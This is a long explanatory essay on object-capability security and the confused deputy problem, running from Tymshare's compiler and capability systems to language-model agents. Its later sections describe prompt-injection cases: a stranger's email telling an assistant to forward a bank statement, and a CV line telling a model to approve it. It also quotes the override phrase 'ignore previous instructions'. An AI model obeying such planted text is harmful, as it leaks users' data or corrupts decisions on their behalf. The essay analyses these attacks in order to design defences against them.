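# Object-capability security and the confused deputy problem in language-model agents

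## Capabilities, access lists and the confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to misuse its own authority. The system allows the program's request, though it would have refused the person who benefits. One way to try to prevent this is object-capability security, in which a program can act only through unforgeable references called capabilities. Each capability both identifies a thing, such as a file, printer or mailbox, and permits its use. Both ideas grew out of time-sharing, in which many customers used one large computer at once. They matter again because of agents, programs in which a language model chooses which operations to carry out while reading text from many sources, some of them hostile.

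### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper in which Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time-sharing services. He says the events happened about eleven years earlier and that he changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A customer ran it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file whose name the staff had built into the compiler. Writing there required special permission, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own home directory.

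Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked it to open the file for writing. The operating system did so because the compiler had the home files license. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with its debugging output.

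Hardy considers several checks that a programmer might add to the code that writes the debugging file, and each has a problem. The compiler could refuse any file name outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output to other directories. It could refuse names that begin with SYSX, but nobody had invented that name when the programmers wrote the code, and a person with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but that would leave every other sensitive file in the directory exposed, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever the staff added a new one.

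Hardy insists that the debugging code was correct when it was written. It became wrong later, when the staff granted the license for an unrelated purpose. To notice the danger, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file, and even then they would not have known what to change. Adjusting the operating system's rules about who may open what did not help either. Every clause added to allow some category of access opened holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote the rule down, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

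Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use for the next request. The compiler could now ask to open the debugging file "by the authority vested in me by my invoker", and a request to open (SYSX)BILL under that authority would correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats. The scheme also did not extend in any obvious way to kinds of authority other than file access, and the changes spread through the system.

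Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who typed RUN and the license. It needed the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but when it asked to open a file, it could not indicate which authority it was using. "The compiler had no way of expressing these intents!" Hardy writes. He also mentions a related problem, which is that a program receives all the authority of whoever runs it, so a dishonest compiler, known in security as a Trojan horse, could do anything to that person's files.

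His remedy is to stop using file names for this purpose. The installer gives the compiler a capability to the statistics file, and the user, when starting the compiler, gives it a capability to the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler uses each capability to write the corresponding output. A user without access to the billing file cannot hand over a capability to it, and the compiler has none of its own because its job never required one. The home files license, by contrast, had given the compiler access to the whole directory.

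The remedy still depends on decent programming, because a compiler that mixed up its two capabilities would write debugging output over the statistics. But it prevents a correct program from doing damage just because a user typed a file name. Hardy also claims, though the compiler example doesn't depend on it, that systems built on capabilities turned out smaller than comparable systems built on access lists and performed excellently. He gives no measurements of size or performance, and he was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS.

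### Dennis and Van Horn's capability lists

Hardy had heard of capabilities before the billing file disappeared, but had thought them tidy and unnecessary. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966 in a design for a supervisor, the core of an operating system that runs many computations at once for different people. Levy (1984) describes that design plainly in *Early Capability Architectures*.

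Every running process in the system has a pointer to a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry locates an object and records the permitted actions. For a segment, which is a stretch of memory, an entry might allow reading only, reading and writing, or execution without reading. Another bit shows whether the holder owns the object and so may delete it. The entry locates the object by a unique code that the supervisor assigns when it creates the object, so the supervisor can later move the object in memory without invalidating any C-list.

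A process uses a capability by giving its position in the list. For example, it might ask to write to the segment in entry 3. The supervisor looks up entry 3 of that process's list, finds the object, and checks that the entry allows writing. The scheme's security depends on the fact that only the supervisor can alter the list, so a process can give any number but cannot create an entry. Anyone can refer to the billing file by typing (SYSX)BILL, but the number 3 refers only to whatever the supervisor has put in entry 3 of the requesting process's own list. If that entry is empty, the request fails.

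Capabilities move between lists under similar control. A process can create a subordinate process, which starts with an empty C-list, and copy into that list only capabilities it holds itself. It can reduce the rights as it copies, so a parent that can read and write a segment can give the subordinate permission only to read it. Dennis and Van Horn had debugging in mind, so that a programmer could run a procedure that might be faulty without exposing everything else to its errors.

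They also described protected procedures, which come close to what Hardy needed. The owner of such a procedure creates an entry capability and gives it to other people, each of whom can then call the procedure and pass it one capability from their own list. The supervisor starts a new process that works from the procedure's C-list, with the caller's capability added. The caller cannot reach the procedure's private objects, and the procedure cannot reach any of the caller's objects except the one passed to it. If Tymshare had installed its compiler this way, the compiler's list would have contained an entry for STAT, each user would have passed an entry for an output file, and neither the compiler's list nor the user's would have contained BILL.

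People need to refer to files by name, so Dennis and Van Horn added directories that pair text names with capabilities. A process can look up a name only in a directory for which it already holds a capability. When a user logs in, the supervisor gives the first process a capability to that user's root directory, from which it can reach everything the user has stored. A program that runs with that same C-list has all of the user's authority, much as a program at Tymshare did. To give a program less authority, someone has to run it with a shorter C-list.

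The first working version ran at MIT on a modified PDP-1, an early minicomputer with five typewriter terminals. Its operating system kept each C-list in a few memory locations that programs could neither read nor change. The system used capabilities only for larger resources such as files, terminals and tapes. Students worked on it until the mid-1970s.

### Opening a file by name

Most operating systems took a different approach. Suppose that Alice, on Unix, types "cp foo.txt bar.txt" to copy one file to another. Alice is the principal, meaning the person, organisation or program on whose behalf a program acts. The two file names provide designation, which means they indicate what the action applies to but confer no right to do anything. The file foo.txt has an access-control list, stored with the file, that records who may do what to it. This list allows Alice to read the file. Authority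 is what a program can bring about, directly or through other programs. The copying program has a great deal of authority because it runs as Alice and can open any file that she could.

When a program asks the system to open foo.txt, it supplies the file's name and requests read access. The request succeeds because of who is running the program, and the program doesn't have to present a key. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that takes effect without the program selecting it.

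The example and its file names come from Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, which compares the command with a second one, "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt". The second command makes the same copy, but the shell, the program that reads Alice's typing, opens both files itself and passes them to the copying program, which refers to them by number. These numbers work much like positions in a C-list. In today's Unix the second program still runs with all of Alice's authority, but it needs only the two open files to do this job. The first program needs the rest of her authority because nobody can tell in advance which names Alice will type.

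In their much-cited 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. Their section *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* compares access-list and capability systems. In the access-list version, when a program tries to write to a segment, the processor sends the memory system the request and the current principal's identifier, which it takes from a protected register. The memory system searches the segment's list for that identifier and performs the write if the permissions next to it include writing. A capability system has no list to search and checks only whether the program has the capability.

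The identifier in that procedure comes from the register, and the program making the request cannot choose it. Saltzer and Schroeder also describe an extension in which the register holds several identifiers at once, so that a user can belong to groups. The check then accepts a match between any of the identifiers and any entry on the list. They intended this as a convenience for people who work in teams, but Hardy's compiler was in much the same position, because the user's authority and the license were both in force and either was enough to open a file.

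Hardy leaves it as an exercise for readers to show that access lists do not solve the problem. A first attempt might replace the home files license with a separate access list for each file. The compiler would be on the list for STAT but not the list for BILL, so a user who named BILL would be refused. But the same user could name STAT, and the compiler would write debugging output over the statistics because it is on that file's list.

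Checking the user's identity as well does not solve the problem. If the system requires both the compiler and the user to have permission, the compiler can no longer record statistics, because users have no permission to write to STAT. If the access list instead allows the compiler to write to STAT whenever Alice runs it, the compiler can do so whether it is recording statistics or writing Alice's output. The two requests involve the same program, user, file and operation, and differ only in purpose, which the access check has no information about.

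Close's *ACLs don't* argues more generally that access lists cannot decide correctly once an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information needed for the decision is lost when one program passes a request to another. The paper finds the same error behind cross-site request forgery, an attack on websites. A hostile web page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to, say, the visitor's bank. The browser, which is the deputy here, attaches the visitor's login cookie, as it does to every request to that bank, and the bank carries out the request.

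Access lists still had advantages, which Saltzer and Schroeder described. If Doe gives Smith a capability and later regrets it, Doe can disable Smith's copy only by destroying the object. Smith can also pass copies to other people without Doe's knowledge, and Doe would have to search the whole system to find out who can reach the object. With an access list, Doe can revoke access by deleting a name and see who has access by reading the list. Saltzer and Schroeder describe several partial remedies for capabilities. A system could mark a capability so that its recipient cannot copy it, or allow capabilities only in designated segments, which leaves fewer places to search. Doe could also hand out a capability to an intermediate object and later destroy that object, which cuts off everyone who relied on it. They still concluded that designers should, for the time being, keep freely copied capabilities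 in the lowest layer of a system and manage them from access lists above. Miller and colleagues later disputed much of this case against capabilities.

### How a language-model agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot send a message or delete a file by itself, so an agent also has a runtime, the ordinary program around the model that carries out the tool calls the model writes.

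Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual loop. The developer's program sends the model a user's message and a list of tools, with the form of input that each tool expects. The model can reply with a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a set of arguments. In the sample call in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the name is "get_weather" and the arguments are a place, San Francisco, and a unit, celsius. The runtime performs the operation and sends the output back to the model along with the conversation so far. The model then writes another call or a final answer, and the loop continues until there are no more calls. The model never receives the code behind a tool, only the description of its inputs and the result.

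Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's own servers. The model may search, read the results and search again several times before the developer's program receives anything. Text from strangers can therefore influence the model's next call before the developer's code can inspect that text.

A tool that reads mail or pays invoices, unlike one that looks up the weather, needs a credential, typically a password or an access token that someone stored in the runtime beforehand. The model does not need the credential. It outputs "send_email", an address and a message, and the runtime adds the token when it contacts the mail server. Other agents run as ordinary programs on a person's computer and need no separate token for that person's files. *Security Like It's 1977*, a blog post from the security software vendor Semgrep, applies the old complaint about ambient authority to such agents: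 "an application you run can do anything you can do".

The arrangement has the same parts as the one at Tymshare. The address in the tool call is a string of characters, like the name of the debugging file, and the stored token corresponds to the home files license. The simplest runtimes attach the token to every call to the tool, wherever the address came from. A developer can limit the token, for example to reading mail but not sending it, but within those limits the runtime still cannot distinguish an address supplied by the user from one supplied by somebody else.

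Prompt injection is text from an outsider, in material the model reads, that the model treats as an instruction. Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise the day's mail. A stranger's message includes an instruction for any assistant that reads it to forward Alice's latest bank statement to an address the stranger controls. The model writes a call that fetches the statement and another that sends it. The runtime executes both with Alice's token, and the mail server receives a well-formed request from Alice's account.

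Hardy's compiler received the hostile name in the slot for a file name, and its code used the name exactly as its programmers intended. A language model, by contrast, has no comparable slot to confine the stranger's sentence, because the developer's instructions, Alice's request and the stranger's message all reach it in one stretch of text. Markers can show where each part came from, but whether the model summarises the stranger's sentence or obeys it depends on its training. Some writers conclude that language models are inherently confused deputies, while others expect better training to solve the problem.

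### Four meanings of "capability"

The literature on agents uses the word "capability" in four ways, sometimes without defining it. For Dennis, Van Horn and Hardy, it is a reference that both designates a thing and permits its use. Some papers on agents use "capability gating" to mean that a developer chooses which tools to give a model. A tool may be nothing like such a reference. For example, a "send_email" tool that accepts any address lets the model name any mailbox as the recipient. Other papers attach "capabilities" to pieces of data, as labels that record where a value came from and who may receive it. In most writing about AI, a capability is a skill, such as writing code or translating Finnish.

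The word "capability" was ambiguous before language-model agents existed. Miller and colleagues point to "POSIX capabilities", a fixed set of flags for Unix-like systems. One flag lets a program change the owner of any file on the computer, so it grants broad authority without designating a file. Similarly, saying that an agent has "limited capabilities" could mean that it holds few references, has few tools, has a strict label on its data or uses a weak model. Only limiting its references would have protected Tymshare's billing file.

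## The object-capability model and the E language

Dennis and Van Horn gave capabilities to whole processes and had the supervisor maintain the capability lists. The object-capability model applies the same idea to the individual objects that make up a program, each of which combines code with private state. One object can affect another only by sending it a message, and it can send a message only along a reference it already holds. The reference both identifies the receiving object and permits its use, so every reference is a capability, and the system doesn't need to check who is making a request.

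Programmers will recognise most of this model from ordinary object-oriented languages. *Robust Composition* (Miller 2006), a doctoral thesis that sets out the model in detail, argues that such languages mainly need to lose features to fit it. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a pointer, which amounts to forging a reference. Java has variables that belong to a class rather than to a single object, so two objects with no reference to each other can communicate through them. Any code that a Java program loads can also refer to certain system classes by name. Some of those classes carry authority, and a programmer who loads a stranger's code cannot withhold that authority from it.

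Plain data, such as numbers and text, falls outside this scheme. Miller points out that anyone who can work out an integer can have it, even if it is somebody's private key. Much of the later dispute about capabilities concerned whether a system keeps references and data separate.

### How references spread

Writers on the subject usually give objects human names, so in the examples that follow, Alice, Bob, Carol and Ted are pieces of running software. Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol in four ways:

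- Initial conditions: Bob already holds the reference when the system starts, or at whatever moment the analysis begins.
- Parenthood: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment holds the only reference to Carol.
- Endowment: Alice holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob, and builds the reference into Bob's starting state.
- Introduction: Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message that contains the reference to Carol.

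An object can acquire a reference only in these four ways, so Bob cannot look Carol up in a public directory unless somebody has given him a reference to the directory. In Miller's phrase, "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, they can never become connected. If one object bridges them, its code determines what passes between them. An engineer can therefore work out an upper limit on what a hostile program might do by checking which references lead out of it, without reading the program.

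That limit is often too pessimistic, because it assumes that every intermediate object will pass on everything it can. But counting only direct references misses a great deal of indirect authority. Suppose Alice can write to a password file, Bob cannot, and Alice writes whatever Bob asks. Bob has no permission to write to the file, but he has the authority to change it. Miller insists on this distinction because capability programmers control authority largely by writing small objects that stand between other objects, and an analysis of permissions alone cannot account for what those objects do.

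### Lending a folder and taking it back

Suppose Alice has full control of a folder and wants to let Bob read it for a while. The pseudocode below uses two wrappers. The second simplifies a design that David Redell published in 1974.

```
makeReadOnly(folder):
    return an object with
        list():      return folder.list()
        read(name):  return the text of folder.read(name)

makeRevocable(target):
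    enabled = true
    forwarder = an object that, on any message m,
        if enabled:  passes m to target and returns the answer
        otherwise:   fails with "revoked"
    switch = an object with
        revoke():    enabled = false
    return forwarder, switch

Alice:  view = makeReadOnly(folder)
        shared, switch = makeRevocable(view)
        bob.use(shared)

Bob:    ted.use(shared)

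Ted:    shared.read("minutes")         succeeds
        shared.write("minutes", "")    fails: no such method

Alice:  switch.revoke()

Ted:    shared.read("minutes")         fails: revoked
```

The first wrapper attenuates the folder reference, so its holder can do less than the original allows. It has only two methods, one for listing and one for reading. Ted's attempt to write fails because the wrapper has no method for writing, and the system doesn't check any rule about Ted. The second wrapper is a forwarder that passes on every message until Alice switches it off. Alice gives Bob only the forwarder and keeps the switch.

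Bob can pass the forwarder to Ted because Bob also holds a reference to Ted. Alice does not have to approve this or even know about it, which tends to alarm people who are used to access lists. But Bob never had a direct reference to the folder, so Bob could not give Ted more access to it than the forwarder allows. When Alice calls revoke, Bob and Ted lose access at the same moment. To be able to cut off Ted alone, Bob could have wrapped the forwarder in a second one, given that to Ted, and kept the power to revoke it.

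Revoking the forwarder cannot make Ted forget text he has already read. The code also works only because the read method returns text. If it returned a file object, Ted could keep using that object after Alice had revoked the forwarder, and could change the file if the object had a write method. Miller prevents this continued access with a membrane, a forwarder that also wraps every reference passing through it in either direction, so that one switch disables all the wrappers together. Plain data goes through unwrapped, since revocation cannot erase what someone has learned. To keep Ted from writing, a programmer would also have to put a read-only wrapper around each file.

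When the objects run on different machines, the network may fail before the message that revokes access arrives. Miller addresses this with a switch that turns itself off if it loses contact with Alice for longer than a set time.

### Four models and three myths

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted in 1975 that owners could easily revoke capabilities or find out who held them. By 2003, according to Miller and colleagues, such doubts had become common wisdom. Their paper *Capability Myths Demolished* disputes three beliefs. The equivalence myth is that access control lists and capabilities are two forms of the same thing. The confinement myth is that a capability system cannot stop programs from passing their authority on. The irrevocability myth is that nobody can revoke a capability.

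The equivalence myth, that access lists and capabilities are equivalent, comes from a table that Butler Lampson described in 1971. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and permissions in the cells. A column is an access list and a row is a capability list (C-list), so the two seem to hold the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the table shows permissions only at one moment and leaves out the rules for changing them. Two systems with the same table can therefore allow very different changes to it.

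An access list is stored with the file and points to users, while an entry in a C-list points from a program to the file. With an access list, programs need a separate way to name the file, and being able to name it doesn't give them the right to use it. The list also needs names for the users, and someone has to keep those names up to date, so administrators work with a fairly stable set of accounts instead of trying to list every running program. With C-lists, each new program can have its own short list without being registered anywhere.

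Miller and colleagues trace the other two myths to confusion over what a capability is. They distinguish four models and compare them on seven properties. They call the models access lists as columns, capabilities as rows, capabilities as keys, and object capabilities.

| Property | Access lists | Rows | Keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority: does picking out a thing always bring the right to use it? | No | Possible | No | Yes |
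| B. Dynamic subject creation: can a program create new holders of authority? | Not in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management: do holders manage their own authorities? | Not in practice | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
| D. No ambient authority: must a program select the authority it uses? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E. Composability of authorities: can the thing protected also hold authority? | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |
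| F. Access-controlled delegation channels: must one program have access to another to pass it authority? | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| G. Dynamic resource creation: can programs create new things to protect? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four models have property G. It is on the list because POSIX capabilities, with their fixed set of flags, lack it.

The confinement and irrevocability myths are both true of keys. People can copy a key and give it to anyone, so nothing confines it (property F). A door cannot hold a key to another door, so nobody can build a forwarder (property E). Textbooks often explain capabilities as keys or tickets, and Miller and colleagues think this comparison helped spread both myths. In the object model, the forwarder in the folder example is a counterexample to the irrevocability myth. After Alice calls revoke, Bob still holds the reference, but it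 no longer works.

A program that chooses which permission to use for each request can keep the user's permissions separate from its own. If the system instead tries all of the program's permissions on every request, the program can become a confused deputy, using its own permission to do something the user isn't allowed to do. Miller and colleagues therefore regard property D, which requires the program to choose, as the minimum for avoiding confusion. They consider property A better because it prevents a user from naming a file without also handing over the right to use it.

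In 1973 Lampson posed the confinement problem, in which a customer wants to run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program cannot send the data back to its maker. Miller compares this to buying a pocket calculator before wireless. The buyer might distrust the manufacturer but could see that no wires came out of the box. KeyKOS, the operating system from Hardy's company, had a mechanism called a factory that gave the same assurance. The maker supplied only code, and the customer supplied the references that each new copy of the program started with. If none of those references led to the maker, the program could not reach the maker.

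This works only for programs that start under the customer's control. A service already running on its maker's computer may have connections that the customer cannot see. Miller also sets aside covert channels, such as signals that a program sends by varying how long it takes.

Evidence that KeyKOS could confine programs was available well before 2003. Miller and colleagues quote Paul Karger's 1988 thesis, in which he attributes to capability systems "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Eight pages later, Karger reports that KeyKOS solves it.

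### Boebert's attack

In 1984, Earl Boebert made the most influential case against capability systems' ability to enforce confinement, arguing that no unmodified capability machine could enforce a military rule for two levels of secrecy. Under this rule, a low-level program may send information up but not read secrets, and a high-level program may read what is below but not write there. These restrictions keep secrets from flowing down.

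His example has a low-level and a high-level segment of memory, and a program at each level. A trusted component hands out exactly the capabilities that the rule allows, so the low-level program can read and write the low segment, and the high-level program can read it. The attack takes three steps, all of them permitted. First, the low-level program copies its capability to write the low segment into that segment. Next, the high-level program reads the segment and obtains the capability. Finally, the high-level program uses the capability to write secrets where the low-level program can read them.

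Miller and colleagues agree that the attack succeeds against the system Boebert described. The attack requires that a program be able to write a capability anywhere it can write data. KeyKOS and most other capability systems separate the two, so permission to write data into a segment does not include permission to store capabilities there. If the trusted component gives out only data permissions between levels, the low-level program has nowhere to put its capability. Shapiro and Weber later proved formally that a system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce the military rule.

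Miller gives a very short E program that does so. A trusted object creates a variable that can hold only an integer. It gives the low-level program a function that sets the variable and the high-level program a function that reads it. A reference is not an integer, so the low-level program cannot pass one through the variable. It also cannot read back the number it has just written.

Boebert's attack does work where a capability is a piece of data. In a password-capability system such as Amoeba, a distributed operating system of the 1980s, a capability is a string of bits too long to guess. Any program that knows the string can use the object, and it can pass on that authority by sending the string as text. Some designers of password-capability systems found ways around this, but by default such systems are open to the attack. Close's *Web-key* brought the same approach to the web by representing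 a permission as an https address.

The exception matters because a network carries only bits. If a program sends all its data, including its secret keys, to a program on another machine, nobody else on the network can tell the two apart. Miller concedes that no mechanism, including capabilities, can then prevent Boebert's attack. So the strong guarantees hold within one machine or among machines that trust the same platform, and only weaker ones hold across the open internet.

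### E

Miller and others built the E language to work in both settings. It began at the company Electric Communities, which released it as open source when its business plans changed. E has no user accounts or access lists. An object can use whatever it has a reference to, and programmers express every finer rule by writing objects such as the read-only view.

One of Miller's examples is an object that stores an account balance and notifies other programs, such as a spreadsheet, when the balance changes. In the first version, the same object has methods for subscribing and for setting the balance, so any subscriber could publish a false balance. The fix is to use two objects that share the same variable. One can set the balance and the other can only report it. The account manager keeps the first and gives out the second. The spreadsheet then can't publish a false balance, even without a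 permission check, because it has no reference to the object that sets it.

E also deals with interference caused by timing. Suppose the balance object notifies its subscribers by calling each in turn. If one subscriber raised an error, the rest would not be notified. A subscriber could also cause a second change of balance before the others had been notified of the first, so that some received the two balances in the wrong order. The problem is worse in programs with several threads, which run at once over the same memory.

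To prevent this, E groups objects into vats, each with one thread and a queue of undelivered messages. An object can call another object in the same vat immediately and wait for the answer, as in most languages. It can also use an eventual send, written `<-`, which queues the message and lets the sender continue at once. The vat takes one message from the queue and finishes running the code it triggers before taking the next. If the balance object notifies its subscribers by eventual sends, it queues all the notifications before any subscriber can react to one.

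Objects in different vats can communicate only by eventual sends, so a program elsewhere can add a message to a vat's queue but cannot interrupt work in progress. Nothing in a vat ever waits for a lock, so two vats cannot get stuck waiting for each other's locks. The design is somewhat awkward, and Miller admits that it may not suit problems in which many processors must constantly update the same data.

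An eventual send returns before there is an answer, so E gives the sender a promise, a reference that will later point to the result. The sender can already send messages to the promise, which holds them and passes them on when the result exists. For example, a program could ask a remote folder for a file and, without waiting, ask the promised file for its length. Both requests travel together, which saves a round trip across the network. E's documentation on ERights compares this to sending a small program for the other machine to run. JavaScript later adopted promises too, but they differ from E's. According to *Promises in E*, a post on a JavaScript design list, a pending E promise is a kind of reference rather than an object, so it has no methods of its own.

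References between machines need cryptography. Each vat creates a public and a private key, and a short fingerprint of the public key serves as its identity. When a vat first shares a reference to one of its objects, it gives that object a long random number, which Miller calls a Swiss number after the bank accounts that supposedly open to anyone who knows the number. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are in three different vats and Alice introduces Bob to Carol. Alice's vat sends Bob's vat the identity of Carol's vat, hints about its network location, and Carol's Swiss number. Bob's vat contacts the address and reveals the number only after the other side proves that it has the right private key. This keeps an impostor from posing as Carol, while strangers can't forge a reference without knowing the Swiss number.

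If attackers take over an entire machine, they can misuse every remote reference that any object on it held, but they gain no others. Alice's programmer can treat the hostile machine as a single untrustworthy object and decide accordingly what to give it. However, a Swiss number is a password capability, so E's remote references have the weakness that Boebert found.

### Three parties who do not trust each other

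In Hardy's story, the operators do not trust users with the compiler's files, and users do not want to give the compiler access to all of their own. Tyler Close of HP Labs argued in *ACLs don't* that access lists cannot support correct decisions in such cases, because when one program passes on a request, the request no longer shows who chose the file. Close attributes both cross-site request forgery and clickjacking to this fault. In clickjacking, a hostile web page hides another site's button under something harmless, so that a visitor's click sends a request the visitor never meant to make.

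One reply is to give the system more information. Java, for example, can inspect the chain of calls that led to a request and refuse it if any caller lacks permission. In a message that van Kesteren (2009) quotes on a web standards list, Close answers that this fails in browsers because a browser can tell only which site a script's page came from, and small programs from several sources may run in the same page.

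Researchers had already found a different weakness in call inspection. A paper co-written by Naumann explains that untrusted code may influence a later action but return before it happens, so the code no longer appears in the call chain. Keeping a full history of what has run is safer, but it can block legitimate actions just because some less trusted code ran earlier. The paper proposes checking the code that was actually responsible for an action. It predates Close's paper and so is not a reply to him, but it limits his argument, which is strong against lists based only on who is asking and weaker against systems that also track what influenced the request.

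Another reply is that the deputy should check whether the user may touch the file. Alan Karp, a longtime capability researcher, objected to this in a mailing-list discussion that Miller began with *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026). The deputy would have to know the user's permissions, and in fields such as health care, having that knowledge can be illegal. Karp also thinks the usual advice to clean up inputs rests on mistaking the problem for a bug in the deputy. He defines a confused deputy as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else".

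Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Close. He submitted *ACLs don't* to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2009, but the symposium rejected it, and HP Labs issued it as a report. That December, the wider argument broke out on the same web standards list. Adam Barth, a browser security researcher, doubted that a committee could design around "a difference in security philosophy dating back to the 70s" and preferred to leave the matter to the scientific community. Miller (2009) challenged him to cite any published response to the capability side's refutations, and attributed the lack of one to "ignorance and avoidance".

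A lack of published replies is weak evidence either way, since researchers who find an argument unconvincing rarely write a paper to say so. Miller said that referees had also rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*, and he advised people to read the referees' criticisms, especially Boebert's. Much of the case for capabilities comes from a small group of people who designed or built capability systems.

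### Where the model is in use

KeyKOS ran commercially on IBM mainframes in the 1980s. According to Hardy, it had directories and other familiar facilities, and programs reached all of them through capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended the reverse, with access lists on top and capabilities hidden underneath. KeyKOS was also very reliable. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introductory essay, reports that some of its processes ran for years, and that a few kept running even when the computer beneath them was replaced. KeyKOS's successors EROS, CapROS and Coyotos had little money and little effect outside research.

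The seL4 kernel has done better. Researchers at NICTA in Australia, influenced by KeyKOS, wrote it from scratch and proved mathematically that its code meets its specification. It is used in fields that will pay for such assurance, including military avionics. An avionics device has a narrow job and few old programs to support, so its makers can switch operating systems without asking anyone else to change.

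Capsicum, part of the Unix-like system FreeBSD, takes a more gradual route. Unix programs already refer to open files by number, and Miller and colleagues regard those numbers as nearly equivalent to object capabilities. But a Unix program can also open other files by name. Capsicum lets a program enter a mode that it cannot leave, in which the system refuses to open anything by a global name. The program can then use only the open files and connections that it holds or that another program passes to it, and each of these can carry its own restrictions.

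Hardened JavaScript does something similar within a programming language. It freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so one package cannot tamper with them to attack another. It also runs each package with only the references its loader supplies. This suits JavaScript because a typical application includes hundreds of packages written by strangers. Newer projects have also adopted E's approach to networks. Spritely Institute's *The Heart of Spritely* describes a system for peer-to-peer applications and uses the slogan "If you don't have it, you can't use it."

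Object-capability systems have not displaced access lists. Habitat Chronicles classes Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS and Android as fundamentally access-list systems. The main obstacle is existing software, which relies on file names. When a person picks a document from a menu, the operating system typically gives the program a file name, which the program then uses to open the file. Programs also find their settings and libraries by name. An operating system that stopped accepting file names would break nearly every program written for it. Rewriting a program to need only references adds little protection if the operating system still gives it access to everything.

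Access lists also show who could have opened a given file, which managers and investigators often ask. Lecture slides from POSTECH (2025), a South Korean university, still describe finding this out as easy with access lists and hard with C-lists, and call access lists the "natural" choice for everyday situations. Forwarders make it harder to determine, because a list of everyone with a direct reference to the file leaves out everyone who reaches it through a wrapper.

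Habitat Chronicles replies that the accountability an access list provides is partly an illusion. Assistants commonly know their bosses' passwords, and when they use them, the list shows the boss's name. A forwarder could instead record who received access and why. In the 2009 exchange, Miller pointed to Horton, a protocol he and others had designed to let capability systems attribute actions to the people responsible. Both replies show that capability systems can provide accountability, but somebody has to build it, whereas an access list comes with at least a rough version.

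A last obstacle is that few people learn what the problem is. In the 2026 discussion that Miller started, Jonathan Shapiro, who built EROS, wrote that most software developers, and even most of the security community, do not understand ambient authority or the trouble caused by separating authority from designation. Karp added that he keeps encountering the same misunderstandings among people who work on AI agent safety.

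## The view that language models are confused deputies by nature

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the part of British intelligence that advises on computer security, published a plain version of this view on 8 December 2025. The writer, whom the centre identifies only as David C, was its technical director for platforms research. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* addresses security professionals who think prompt injection is a new form of a fault they already know how to fix.

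### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its code inserts the visitor's text directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and perhaps read or alter the whole database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value to look up.

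Prompt injection looks similar, but it has no equivalent of the parameterised query. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. A database engine treats commands differently from values, whereas a language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line in one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, and predicts a likely next token.

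Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions, mark which passages are data, or run a detector over incoming text. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He is especially wary of filters for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

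He therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but can only make attacks on a language model less likely to succeed and limit the harm when one does. Designers should assume that anyone whose text reaches the model can use every tool it has, and should use ordinary code to restrict what the system can do. They should also keep logs, because attackers usually need several tries and their failed tool calls may reveal them. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

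The premise is sound for current models, but the conclusion goes too far. Because these models have no separate channel for instructions, nothing guarantees that they will distinguish instructions from data. That doesn't show that training could never make them do so reliably. David C himself wavers, writing in one place that the risk "can't be mitigated" and in another that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fully mitigate it. Attack success rates are already fairly low in some tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, gives a rate of 3.4% for several common strategies, though an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed.

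### Dropping to the stranger's privileges

David C also quotes a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the ...". Under this rule, once Alice's mail agent reads a stranger's message, the runtime would let the agent do only what the stranger could already do, which is little more than send Alice mail. The injected request for her bank statement would fail because strangers cannot open her bank statements. The rule resembles Tymshare's "switch hats" call, except that the source of the text determines the hat.

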